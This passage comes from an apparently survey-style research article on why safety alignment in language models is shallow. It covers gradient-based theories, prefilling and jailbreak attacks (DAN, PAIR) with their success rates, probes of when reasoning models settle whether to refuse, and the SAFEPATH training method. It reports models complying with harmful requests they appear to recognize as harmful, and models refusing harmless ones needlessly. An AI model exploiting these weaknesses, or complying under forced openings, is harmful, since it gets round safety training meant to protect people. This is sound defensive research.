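The covariance measures how the expected harm after each possible next token varies with the weight change that would make that token more likely. If every possible next token leaves the expected harm unchanged, the covariance is zero and the model learns nothing from that position. Young defines the harm horizon as the point after which the harm no longer depends on later tokens, and beyond it the gradient is exactly zero. More data or better optimization wouldn't change this, so on Young's account shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objective, not a failure to reach it.

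Few real outputs have a sharp horizon, so Young also measures how much of the variation in harm arises at each position. These amounts add up to the total variance, and the size of the gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of the amount there. In the toy model, the opening accounts for about 95% of the variance when $m$ is 2% and $r$ is 5%, but the correction step accounts for about 95% when $m$ is 10% and $r$ is 95%. The theorem therefore implies that training concentrates wherever the model's own outputs leave the outcome undecided, which is the start in a chat model that refuses with stock phrases but need not be in other models.

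The main derivation assumes that the probabilities at each position can be adjusted separately, but in a real model they depend on shared weights. In an appendix, Young accounts for this and finds that training on the opening can also change later positions, but that beyond the horizon these changes are uncorrelated with harm. Young therefore predicts that an aligned model may diverge from its base model late in a harmful answer without being any more likely to abandon that answer.

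That prediction goes further than the proof, which averages over outputs the model writes itself and so doesn't cover forced openings. Training on openings might incidentally make a model better or worse at recovering from a forced opening. To find out, an experimenter would have to measure both the divergence and the chance of recovery.

To make alignment deeper, Young adds a term to the objective that puts the model partway into supplied harmful answers and penalizes it when it is unlikely to produce a token such as "Sorry". Beyond the horizon, the best response to this penalty has a simple form. If the base model would turn back at a given token with probability $p_0$, the new probability is

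$$P^* = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \beta\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in Qi and colleagues' constrained loss and $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty at that position. With $p_0$ at 0.1% and $\beta = 5$, the chance of turning back rises to about 13% per token. The price is a KL divergence of about 0.5 at every position where this applies, which Young expects to cost some fluency or knowledge. The rarer turning back is in the base model, the larger the penalty has to be. The term is an idealized form of Qi and colleagues' recovery examples.

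### Predictable text teaches little

Neither argument explains why supervised fine-tuning on complete refusals would produce shallow alignment. An example refusal may be hundreds of tokens long, and the training loss includes every token. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the later tokens have little effect because the base model could already predict them.

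They call this property autoregressive consistency. A base model has it on a set of responses if, for any small number $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$:

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1-\epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

They assume this holds for refusals and harmful answers alike. A base model given "I cannot fulfill your" needs almost no training to continue with "request".

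The next step concerns the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw score for each token into a probability. When one token already has nearly all the probability, changing the scores slightly has little effect. If there are only two tokens, the effect of a small change in one token's score on its probability is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. For a full vocabulary, let $A_t$ be the table of how every score affects every probability at position $t$. Lyu and colleagues show that the sum of its squared entries is small at late positions:

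$$\|A_t\|_F^2 \le 1 - p(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t})^2 < 2\epsilon$$

If the scores change with the weights at a rate of at most $C$, the probabilities at late positions change at a rate below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. Each late token then contributes little to the gradient, and the early tokens that start the refusal dominate it. This holds for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the method Kumar and colleagues used.

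The paper's main theorem extends this argument from the first update to a whole run. It shows that each update weakens the consistency only slightly, so late tokens stay predictable and the model continues to learn little from them. At the end of the run, the late probabilities are still within a chosen distance of the base model's. The theorem requires bounded gradients and second derivatives, as well as small steps. The permitted step size shrinks as the number of steps grows, which in effect caps the total distance the weights can move. The result therefore applies to fairly light training and leaves open what would happen in a long run.

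The larger difficulty is the assumption about probabilities. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose steeply after the first few positions, as the theory requires, but leveled off around 0.5 rather than near 1. They accept that this supports only a weaker form of the assumption, but point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many different words could come next.

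The difference matters for the proof. The squared entries of $A_t$ never add up to more than 1/4, so a bound of $2\epsilon$ is informative only when the next token has a probability above 87.5%, and it adds nothing at 50%. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the score of each target token with a strength of one minus its probability, so a late token at 50% still gets a substantial push of 0.5, about half the 0.99 for an early token at 1%. A weaker version of the argument may still hold, because if the alternatives to the target token are other wordings of the same refusal, most of the remaining push changes the wording rather than safety.

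The DPO results of Kumar and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the strict version, because standard DPO made unsafe tokens much less likely well past the opening, at positions where the theorem predicts almost no change. Once DPO starts to lower the probability of a token in an unsafe response, the token is no longer predictable, and training lowers its probability more strongly.

Supervised fine-tuning faces another obstacle besides predictability. Every late token in an ordinary refusal example comes after a refusal, so even a strong training signal on those tokens would teach the model to keep refusing, not to turn back from a harmful answer. Learning to keep refusing is also useful. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage inserted well into a refusal can turn it into compliance, so a longer safe opening is not enough.

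### Fading gradients and permanent refusals

Bach and colleagues argue that gradients weaken with position in any model that learns to predict one token after another, so safety training stops before it has finished changing the later part of the response. They give two reasons for the weakening. Early tokens depend on less preceding text, so the training signal reaches the relevant weights more directly. Early tokens also influence all later predictions and so receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term.

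They argue for this mechanism but don't prove it, and the first reason is doubtful. These models are all transformers, in which a prediction passes through the same number of layers at every position, and each position has direct access to all earlier ones. That reason would also apply to any long text, yet language models learn to predict tokens thousands of positions into a document. The second reason is true of the activations at early positions, but it doesn't follow that training neglects the predictions at late ones.

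Their experiments test the proposed fix more than the proposed cause. In one, they ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alongside its base model and lowered the score of each token that the base model favored more than the aligned model did, in proportion to the difference. The success rate of four-token prefilling attacks fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most scores on tests of general ability changed by no more than one or two points, although one on recognizing toxic text fell by almost five. Because this procedure amplifies the differences alignment has already made, its success suggests that safety training had a useful effect at the positions just after a forced opening, but one too weak to change the outcome without amplification.

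Bach and colleagues then trained a similar effect into the weights to avoid running two models at once. They penalized high scores for the 100 tokens that the base model favored most in harmful contexts, and trained the model to imitate an exaggerated version of the aligned model.

| Model | Prefilling success before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
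| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

On 384 prefilled requests to Qwen-3-8B, the number of safe responses that explicitly reasoned about safety rose from 9 to 196. So the later positions are trainable, and training them helps the model recover. But this training would also help if the gap had come from the lack of sampled mistakes or from predictable text, so these results aren't evidence for fading gradients over the other explanations.

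How deep alignment ought to go is a separate question, which Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, approach through Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A language model with a limited context fits this description exactly if each state is the whole text so far. Kao and colleagues define safety depth as the position in the output at which the model refuses, and they assume that fine-tuning amounts to repeated adjustments of the table of transition probabilities:

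$$Q_t = Q_0 + \alpha\gamma^t B$$

Here $Q_0$ is the table before training, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes successive adjustments smaller. $B$ raises the chance of staying in a refusal and lowers the chance of leaving it. The theorem gives a number of steps after which the chance of leaving a refusal is at most $\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that number is 65. A corollary gives the greatest depth at which refusals become nearly permanent for a given learning rate and number of steps. Another result shows that several models with shallower alignment can together meet a safety target that each would miss alone.

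The theory assumes much of its conclusion. The adjustments push toward staying in a refusal by definition, and a further assumption makes refusal absorbing, meaning that a model that starts refusing never stops. Lyu and colleagues' inserted passages show that real models can stop. The formula can also produce probabilities above 1, so Kao and colleagues rescale the table in their simulations. And it doesn't give a recommended number of tokens for any actual model, because nobody could write down $Q_0$ for a system with that many states.

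Kao and colleagues first tested the theory on a four-state chain, where the chance of leaving the refusal state fell from about 75% to below 1% over 50 adjustments. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that fine-tuning works this way. They also trained three small language models on 100 harmful instructions. For Gemma 2B, the average safety score was 0.35 without safety training, 0.42 with refusals at the start of the examples, 0.46 with Qi-style recovery examples, and 0.61 with examples whose phrases rotate so that the refusal can appear anywhere. This order is consistent with the idea that refusals should appear at many depths. But the model that judged safety had only about one billion parameters, and Kao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly test whether the trained models remained useful.

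### From short refusals to long traces

The sampling argument needs the fewest changes to apply to reasoning models. It requires only that the model learns from its own outputs and rarely makes the mistake in question, so it applies to outputs of any length and to both traces and answers. It also applies to needless refusals, because a model that seldom starts to refuse harmless requests gets little practice at noticing that a refusal was a mistake.

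A wrong opening is harder to define in a trace. The first sentence may only restate the request, and the trace can go wrong, recover and go wrong again. A single $m$ and $r$ can't represent this, but a Markov chain without absorbing states can. Suppose that at each sentence a trace on a safe course has a 1% chance of going wrong, and one on an unsafe course has a 9% chance of returning. If someone forces a bad opening, the chance of being on an unsafe course is about 21% after 20 sentences and 10.5% after 50. With a good opening, it is just under 10% after 50 sentences. By then the opening has little effect, and the chance depends almost entirely on how often the model goes wrong compared with how often it returns.

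Whether real traces are like this is conjecture. If a model almost never leaves either course, the effect of the opening lasts through a long trace, just as it does through a short refusal. A model may have learned to reverse course when solving math problems, but it won't necessarily do so when the mistake is about safety.

Young's gradient formula also applies to reasoning models, because it holds for outputs of any length, but it does not follow that their training is shallow. In a reasoning model, the harm horizon could lie thousands of tokens into the output. Reward-based training gets little signal after the model has decided whether to comply, which may happen in the first sentence or, if the model really weighs the request in its trace, much later. This is a reason to expect a connection between when a model judges and which positions training changes. In either case, the answer that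 follows the trace may be vulnerable. If the trace always determines the answer, training rarely teaches the model to stop partway through a harmful answer that contradicts its trace.

Ma and colleagues found a late divergence peak near their models' stated decision, which is some evidence that the positions where training concentrates can move with the decision. Overwriting that decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. The reply can therefore still depend on a single decision when that decision comes later in the output, although they report that training also made the reply itself more resistant.

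Young's analysis has limits that matter more for traces than for refusals. It treats harm as a known function of the exact tokens, but a model can commit to a harmful plan in one sentence of its trace and then carry it out in many different wordings. The analysis also considers one prompt at a time, so it doesn't rule out a model having a late horizon on the requests it was trained on and an early one on unfamiliar requests.

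Autoregressive consistency is the least certain to carry over to reasoning traces. Lyu and colleagues measured it on refusals and harmful answers, where the text soon becomes predictable. A trace that compares several readings of a request should be harder to predict, so each of its later tokens would get a stronger training signal in supervised fine-tuning. A trace also has many more late tokens, and the proof's upper limit on their combined contribution grows in proportion to their number, so it is 50 times as high for 5,000 late tokens as for 100. The actual contribution could be far smaller, but the theorem gives no strong reason to expect supervised fine-tuning on long traces to be shallow. Such training could reach much further into the output than training on refusals does, but it would teach recovery only if some example traces contained a mistake and its correction.

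## Observations: when reasoning models settle whether to refuse

The first words of a chat model's reply tend to reveal whether it is refusing, but those of a reasoning trace usually don't. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled responses from two distilled models, small models that learned to reason by imitating the outputs of DeepSeek's much larger R1. The vast majority of these responses began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. To find out when such a model makes this decision, researchers have to examine its activations, or cut its traces short and see whether it then refuses.

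### The outcome at the first token

Ri and colleagues tested whether activations at the first token of the trace predict the outcome. They studied four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. For this test they used 2,500 harmful requests, most of them disguised, and 6,750 harmless requests that tend to provoke needless refusals. They chose hard requests because the better-aligned models rarely comply with harmful requests from most standard collections, which leaves few mistakes to study.

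Each model wrote one trace and one answer per request. The answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four classifier models labeled it one. Ri and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict this label from the first token's activations, and tested it on requests not used in training.

The main reported result is an AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95 across the four models, and between 0.90 and 0.97 with harmful and harmless requests pooled. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on refusals and on compliant answers, was 76% to 88%. A second probe that received only the text of the first token scored about 0.50 to 0.52 on three of the models and 0.60 on GPT-OSS-20B. The first word therefore carries little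 of the information that the probe finds in the activations, as one would expect if nearly every trace starts with "Okay".

Telling harmful requests from harmless ones wouldn't have helped the probe much here. Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of the harmful requests and refused 6% of the harmless ones, while GPT-OSS-20B complied with 27% and refused 45%. A rough calculation from the four models' rates suggests that a perfect detector of harmful requests would have predicted refusals with a balanced accuracy of only 54% to 62%. The probe picked up something closer to what each model was about to do. That could still be a property of the request, such as a style of disguise that usually gets that model to comply, rather than a decision.

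Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 positions within the prompt. The probes predicted poorly over most of the user's request and improved sharply near its end, which means that much of the information exists before the model writes anything. Some improvement there is likely in any model, because the last words of a request can change its meaning and the end of the prompt is where the model computes what to write next.

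A further measurement compared the average activations of traces that ended in refusal with those of traces that ended in compliance. Relative to the spread within each group, the two averages were far apart at the first token, much closer through the middle of the trace, and far apart again at the end. Five more models showed the same pattern, including a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Halfway through, traces about different requests contain very different text, which increases the spread within each group, so the smaller separation there doesn't necessarily mean that the information disappears.

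### Cutting the trace short

A successful probe shows that the outcome is predictable, but the trace might still be able to change it. To test this, Ri and colleagues generated eight traces per request and cut each one off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From every cut they sampled eight final answers and computed

$$\text{Continuation variance}(B) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[\,4\,q_{m,B}\,(1-q_{m,B})\,\big]$$

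Here $q_{m,B}$ is the share of refusals among the eight answers that follow the first $B$ percent of trace $m$. The factor of 4 sets the maximum at 1, reached when the answers split evenly. If every answer were a coin flip, the average would be 0.875, because eight flips often split unevenly.

The measured value was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut in all four models and fell further as more of the trace remained. Ri and colleagues conclude that thinking resembles completing a prefix more than deliberating with the outcome still open.

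An average of 0.2 can arise in different ways, though. Every shortened trace might have about a 6% chance of producing the less common outcome, or 77% of the traces might be completely settled while the other 23% have an even chance of either outcome. In the second case, later thinking would matter for many requests.

The shortest cut also keeps a fifth of the trace, which is 200 tokens if the trace has 1,000. A low variance at that cut is evidence that the model settles early whether to refuse, but it doesn't show that the model does so at the first token. The formula compares answers only within the same cut. If the model answers directly after the cut, as it does in the paper's tests of shortened traces, all eight answers could comply at 20% and all eight could refuse at 100%, and the variance would be zero at both cuts.

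Ri and colleagues also generated 32 answers per request with thinking on and 32 with it off. The majority outcome was the same in both conditions for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. Thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and made GPT-OSS-20B refuse both more often. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point changed little.

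A different majority outcome on up to 30% of requests is a substantial effect, so thinking does change what these models do. But it mostly made each model more willing or less willing overall, and no model became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. (These results are for the models as released; Ri and colleagues also compare nine added defenses.)

### When the text changes its mind

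Traces sometimes look like deliberation. A model may write that a request seems dangerous, then that the user probably has a good reason, and then that the risk is too great. Ri and colleagues tested whether such changes of stance affect the answer. They took 500 requests with four traces each and had three frontier models label every sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral. All three models agreed on 64% of sentences, and the researchers used the majority label.

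Wherever a trace switched from one leaning to the other, the researchers cut it just before and just after the passage that made the switch. They then generated 100 answers from each cut and compared the refusal rates.

Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one switch, depending on the model. Of these switches, 71% to 92% had no statistically significant effect on the answer. About three quarters came when the outcome was already locked, meaning that at least 95% of the answers from that point went the same way. When a switch had a significant effect, it moved the outcome in the direction its text indicated 87% to 98% of the time. These models therefore do deliberate in the way developers hope, but not often.

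The counts per trace differ a good deal between models:

| Model | Switches per trace | Switches with a significant effect, per trace | Share with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

GPT-OSS-20B switches between refusing and complying least often in its reasoning, but its switches are the most likely to affect the outcome. How often a model visibly switches in a trace is therefore a poor guide to how much the switching affects the outcome.

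This test covers only reversals. If a model analyzes a request in several neutral sentences and then takes a stance, its trace contains no switch, even if the analysis determined the outcome. The low numbers show that these models seldom reverse course in a way that matters, but they provide little evidence about how the models reach their first stance.

### Holding the trace fixed

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested more directly whether the reasoning trace influences the outcome. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline requests from five standard datasets, and added 500 borderline requests for this analysis because some models refused almost all the others. They tested Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and two models distilled from R1, one based on Llama and one on Qwen.

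For each request, a model wrote five traces and then five answers for each trace. An evaluator model scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific and convincing compliance. If the choice of trace made no difference, answers that followed different traces would vary no more than answers that followed the same one. The table shows the average standard deviation of the scores.

| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
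|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same request, any trace | 0.212 | 0.230 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| Same request, same trace | 0.108 | 0.118 | 0.065 | 0.003 |

Fixing the reasoning trace roughly halved the variation in the distilled Llama and Qwen models and removed 93% of it in GPT-OSS-20B. Once GPT-OSS-20B has written its trace, it almost always makes the same choice about whether to refuse.

Part of the reduction would appear even if traces had no influence. If one of a request's 25 answers complies by chance, the standard deviation of all 25 scores is about 0.20, but the average standard deviation within the five groups is only 0.08, because four of the groups have no variation. For yes-or-no outcomes, this effect alone can lower the average by up to about 60%. The halving in the distilled models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but the drop in GPT-OSS-20B is too large to explain this way.

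The results for individual requests are stronger evidence than the averages. For each model, the scores on some requests had a standard deviation near 0.5 across traces and near zero within each trace. On one request, the distilled Llama model's five traces led to average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with no variation among the answers that followed the same trace. The groups of answers differed only in the trace they followed, so the text of the trace must have caused the difference in scores.

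Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, reached a compatible result by altering activations in the same distilled Llama model. Their intervention reversed refusals less often when they left the original trace in place than when they removed it. It worked best when the model rewrote its trace during the intervention, and the rewritten trace preserved part of the effect after the intervention ended. Both the activations and the written trace seem to affect whether this model refuses.

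### Requests that divide a model

To find where in the trace the outcome forms, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected requests whose outcome depended almost entirely on the trace. The outcome's standard deviation had to be at least 0.43 across a request's traces and average at most 0.03 within them. They sampled 32 such requests for the distilled Llama model and 32 for GPT-OSS-20B. They then cut a trace after its first sentence, its second, its third and so on, and had the model write the rest of the trace and the answer ten times from each point. Because the model could continue thinking, this test measures whether later thinking would change the outcome.

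In the distilled Llama model, the variation dropped sharply near the start of the trace, in many cases after a single sentence, and stayed low. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined more gradually over the whole trace.

To see what distinguished the opening sentences, Yamaguchi and colleagues then started the distilled Llama model's trace with various openings that it had written itself, and sampled 15 continuations of each. Openings with almost the same meaning could lead consistently to opposite outcomes. The model tended to refuse after an opening that presented the request as coming from someone else, and to comply after one that treated the task as the model's own. There were exceptions, and some openings led to both refusals and compliant answers.

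The same openings had broadly similar effects in the distilled Qwen model. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited the pattern from R1, their shared teacher, but they didn't test R1. If they are right, a distilled model may have learned which kinds of opening go with which outcomes without learning to assess the request. This looks much like what Qi and colleagues call shallow alignment, except that it occurs in the trace rather than the reply. However, Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't measure which positions training had changed.

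GPT-OSS-20B took longer than the distilled Llama model to settle whether to refuse, but this might reflect the requests as much as the model. Each model had its own set of requests that it sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In the published examples, the distilled model's requests were plainly harmful, such as one for help with identity theft, while GPT-OSS-20B's were more ambiguous, such as one for a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be illegal.

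Some models may often respond safely to a harmful request in some samples and unsafely in others. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small chat models on safety reasoning written by larger models, then sampled eight responses to each harmful request. In a significant fraction of the cases where a single sample had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. A test with one sample per request would count such a case as a failure, even though the model usually responds safely.

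### Deliberative alignment

GPT-OSS-20B's more gradual behavior may come from its training. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment to teach the model to refuse a wide range of content and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The paper presents this as a remedy for two problems: models without a reasoning trace have no time to think through a borderline request, and models trained on labeled examples have to infer the rules behind the labels.

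Developers start with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but not trained on any safety data. They put the relevant safety rules into its prompt, have it reason about requests, and keep the good examples. They then delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on those examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and apply them in its trace. In a final reinforcement learning stage, a reward model with access to the rules scores the responses.

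The evidence on whether GPT-OSS-20B deliberates is mixed. Consistent with the method's aim, its outcomes depend almost completely on its trace and settle gradually on divided requests, and its changes of stance are more often effective than the other models' are. But the first-token probe predicts its outcomes about as well as the other models', with a pooled AUROC of 0.94, and thinking makes it refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that the model also differs from the distilled models in size, so the contrast can't be attributed to training alone.

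GPT-OSS-20B can use a trace to reach an answer it didn't have at the start. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examined the model's traces on math problems and found that almost all of them began without any detectable guess. Many then moved directly to the final answer, after which further steps seemed to have no influence. The limits on the model's deliberation about safety therefore don't come from a general inability to think before it answers.

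### Predicting the answer from part of a trace

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, measured how prediction improves as a trace gets longer. They used five open models, three from the s1.1 family and two distilled from R1. These models learned to reason from examples of math and science problems and received no safety training afterward.

The researchers gave the models harmful requests from three standard collections and split each reasoning trace into sentences. After each sentence, they had the model answer immediately, and an evaluator labeled the answer safe or unsafe. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activations at the end of each sentence. For comparison, they asked other language models and seven computer science graduate students to predict the outcome from the text of the trace.

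The researchers scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted safe answers that were really safe with the share of safe answers that the predictor found, and has a maximum of 100. On complete traces of 500 tokens from the smallest s1.1 model, the probe scored between 69 and 74, depending on the set of requests. GPT-4.1-nano, which read the text, scored between 51 and 55, and random guessing would have scored between 24 and 33. The probe also did better than the students in a smaller comparison. Students who had studied labeled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had picked up on irrelevant features such as the length of the trace.

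The reasoning text was a poor guide to whether the answer would be safe, because traces that looked safe often led to unsafe answers, and traces that looked unsafe often led to safe ones. Ri and colleagues' finding that most changes of stance have no effect would explain part of this, although the two groups studied different models.

When Chan and colleagues applied the probe to partial traces, its F1 for predicting the final answer rose steadily from about 50 at the start to between 75 and 80 at the end. They estimate that reliable prediction takes about half the trace. Ri and colleagues' probe already did well at the first token, but differences in method could explain the gap. Chan and colleagues report F1, while Ri and colleagues report AUROC, which is on a different scale. Ri and colleagues also trained their probe on the first token itself, using more than 9,000 requests, whereas Chan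 and colleagues had only hundreds of requests and trained the probe used here on complete traces. The information might therefore already be present at the start, with the probe too weak to detect it.

A second result also suggests that models settle early. Chan and colleagues trained separate probes to predict an answer many sentences ahead, and these did worse than the original probe, which had learned only to predict the answer the model would give at that moment. The answer a model would give now is therefore a good guide to the answer it will give later, as one would expect if outcomes seldom change. Chan and colleagues caution that the signal they found may correlate with the outcome without causing it.

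### Recognizing harm and refusing

Some models seem to recognize that a request is harmful and comply anyway. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, applied a refusal probe to every token of the reasoning trace. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal rose early, stayed high through most of the trace, and dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

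Someone who read such a trace only halfway would expect a refusal, but the model goes on to comply. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text. Disabling about 3% of them reduced the attack success rate to below 10%.

Before the drop, the probe may have been detecting harmful requests rather than coming refusals, because its examples of refusals were all responses to harmful requests and its other examples were all ordinary conversations. If so, the models recognized the harm throughout but never refused, rather than first deciding to refuse and then reversing that decision.

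A small experiment with a medical model supports this distinction. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports that signs of concern about safety appeared while the model was still reading in 11 of 14 requests that it went on to refuse, and in none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of an intention to refuse mostly appeared only once it began to answer. When the model complied with an unsafe request, the same signs of concern appeared, but there were no signs of an intention to refuse.

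In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and their co-authors measured how strongly activations pointed in a direction associated with refusal. While reading harmful requests, distilled models partly resembled chat models from the same family, but at the first generated token their refusal signal fell sharply while the chat models' stayed high. Ri and colleagues found the first token especially informative. Despite the apparent conflict, these findings can both hold, because the first concerns the signal's average strength and the second concerns how much it differs between requests. If the signal falls for every request but falls further for those the model will answer, it is weaker on average and still predicts the outcome well.

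A decision that can be predicted early can also still be changed. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied a different decision, whether a reasoning model will call an external tool. A linear probe predicted this with high confidence before the reasoning had properly begun, in some cases before its first token. When the researchers pushed the activations in the opposite direction, the model's behavior flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning trace then often contained reasons for the new choice. The early signal in these models evidently helped produce the behavior.

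### Do the studies disagree?

Ri and colleagues describe how the safety outcome can be read before the reasoning trace begins and rarely changes during it. Yamaguchi and colleagues find that the trace causally influences the outcome. A hypothetical example shows how one model could produce both results.

Suppose a model always refuses 400 out of 1,000 requests and always complies with another 400. On the remaining 200, the first sentence of the trace determines whether the model refuses or complies, and each outcome is equally likely. The activations at the first token show which of these three groups a request belongs to, but not whether the model will refuse a request in the third group. The table compares this model with the ranges that the two research groups measured.

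| Measure | Invented model | Real models |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a first-token probe | 0.98 | 0.84 to 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy of the probe | 90% | 76% to 88% |
| Continuation variance with 20% of the trace fixed | 0 | Below 0.2 |
| Average standard deviation, five traces per request | 0.09 | 0.045 to 0.230 |
| Average standard deviation within a trace | 0 | 0.003 to 0.118 |

For a fifth of requests, the wording of the trace's first sentence determines whether this model refuses. The first-token probe still does even better than it did on the real models, because AUROC and balanced accuracy average over all requests, and the 800 settled ones dominate. Cutting the trace at 20% doesn't reveal the divided requests either, because the first sentence has already determined the outcome by then. Only sampling several traces for the same request shows that the outcome could have been different.

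The main results are compatible, because the trace can affect whether the model refuses even if only its first sentence matters. That influence wouldn't come from deliberation, since a sentence that merely restates the request contains no assessment of it.

The true number of requests that divide these models is unknown. Yamaguchi and colleagues set their thresholds so that each model had at least 32 divided requests (1.3% of the 2,446). For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation of 0.045 means that no more than about a tenth of the requests could have met the threshold. A collection with more borderline requests would presumably divide the models more often.

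Two studies differ in emphasis on GPT-OSS-20B. Ri and colleagues group it with models whose thinking mostly completes an outcome that was already readable at the start, while Yamaguchi and colleagues find that it settles gradually, in contrast to the distilled Llama model. Both may be accurate, since the first description covers a large and varied set of requests and the second covers 32 selected ones. Neither covers the largest commercial models, whose weights and full activations outside researchers usually can't examine.

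### Obvious requests and wrong judgments

It is reasonable for a model to decide early whether to refuse when the request contains everything needed to judge it, as the burglary request does. Thinking longer might even do harm, because the model could invent an innocent purpose for the request. Deciding early is also reasonable when a request is plainly harmless, since a long safety review takes time and may end in a needless refusal.

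Ri and colleagues' attack success rates are consistent with this. On AdvBench, where most of the harmful requests are undisguised, the four models complied with 3% to 12% of requests. On WildJailbreak, where the requests are disguised, compliance ranged from 23% for GPT-OSS-20B to 86% for Qwen3-8B. A quick judgment would usually be right on AdvBench. On WildJailbreak, Qwen3-8B usually judges wrongly, and its thinking seldom corrects the mistake. This would be an equal problem if the wrong judgment formed halfway through the trace.

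## Experiments that train reasoning models to judge safety early

If a reasoning model usually decides early whether to refuse, developers can try to make that early judgment more accurate. Three training methods are based on this idea: SAFEPATH (Jeung and colleagues), PreSafe (Chen and colleagues), and ShallowDefend (Ma and colleagues).

| Method | What the training targets | Where | What it leaves untrained |
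|---|---|---|---|
| SAFEPATH | A fixed safety phrase | First eight tokens of the trace | The rest of the trace and the answer |
| PreSafe | A refusal probability, then a direct refusal | The request itself and the start of the output | What to do once a harmful trace has begun |
| ShallowDefend | A stated decision to comply or refuse | Start of the reply | Turning back from a harmful reply that someone else began |

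### A phrase at the start of the trace

SAFEPATH, which Jeung and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, teaches a model to begin its reasoning trace with "Let's think about safety first" when it receives a harmful request. The training penalty applies only to the eight tokens of this phrase. The training examples end after the phrase, without further reasoning or a refusal, so the model continues to reason as it did before.

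Jeung and colleagues trained the same two distilled models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, one based on Qwen and one on Llama. They used 400 harmful requests for the Qwen model, and 40 for the Llama model along with 40 math problems and worked solutions meant to preserve its reasoning. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, or of successful attacks, before and after training.

| Test | Qwen 7B, before | After | Llama 8B, before | After |
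|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (plainly harmful requests) | 49.2 | 10.4 | 37.3 | 0.0 |
| BeaverTails (often subtler requests) | 41.4 | 12.7 | 36.2 | 7.7 |
| DAN (jailbreak prompts collected online) | 79.0 | 8.3 | 82.7 | 5.7 |
| JailbreakTrigger (13 kinds of jailbreak) | 45.0 | 3.0 | 50.8 | 2.0 |
| Requests translated into nine languages | 9.0 | 4.7 | 16.4 | 1.2 |
| PAIR (another model keeps rewriting the request) | 66.3 | 27.5 | 95.0 | 26.3 |
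| Prefilled trace | 26.2 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 8.6 |

The StrongReject test used only 60 requests, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

When Jeung and colleagues supplied the phrase at the start of the trace without training the model, the StrongReject figures fell to 14.8% and 9.8%, which is most of the improvement that training achieved. (In *First Token Matters*, Yang and colleagues found that the single word "Safety" worked about as well.) With a similar reminder at the end of the trace instead, the figures were 30.4 and 18.1 percentage points higher than with the reminder at the start. This fits the evidence that outcomes settle early, although the two reminders also differed in wording.

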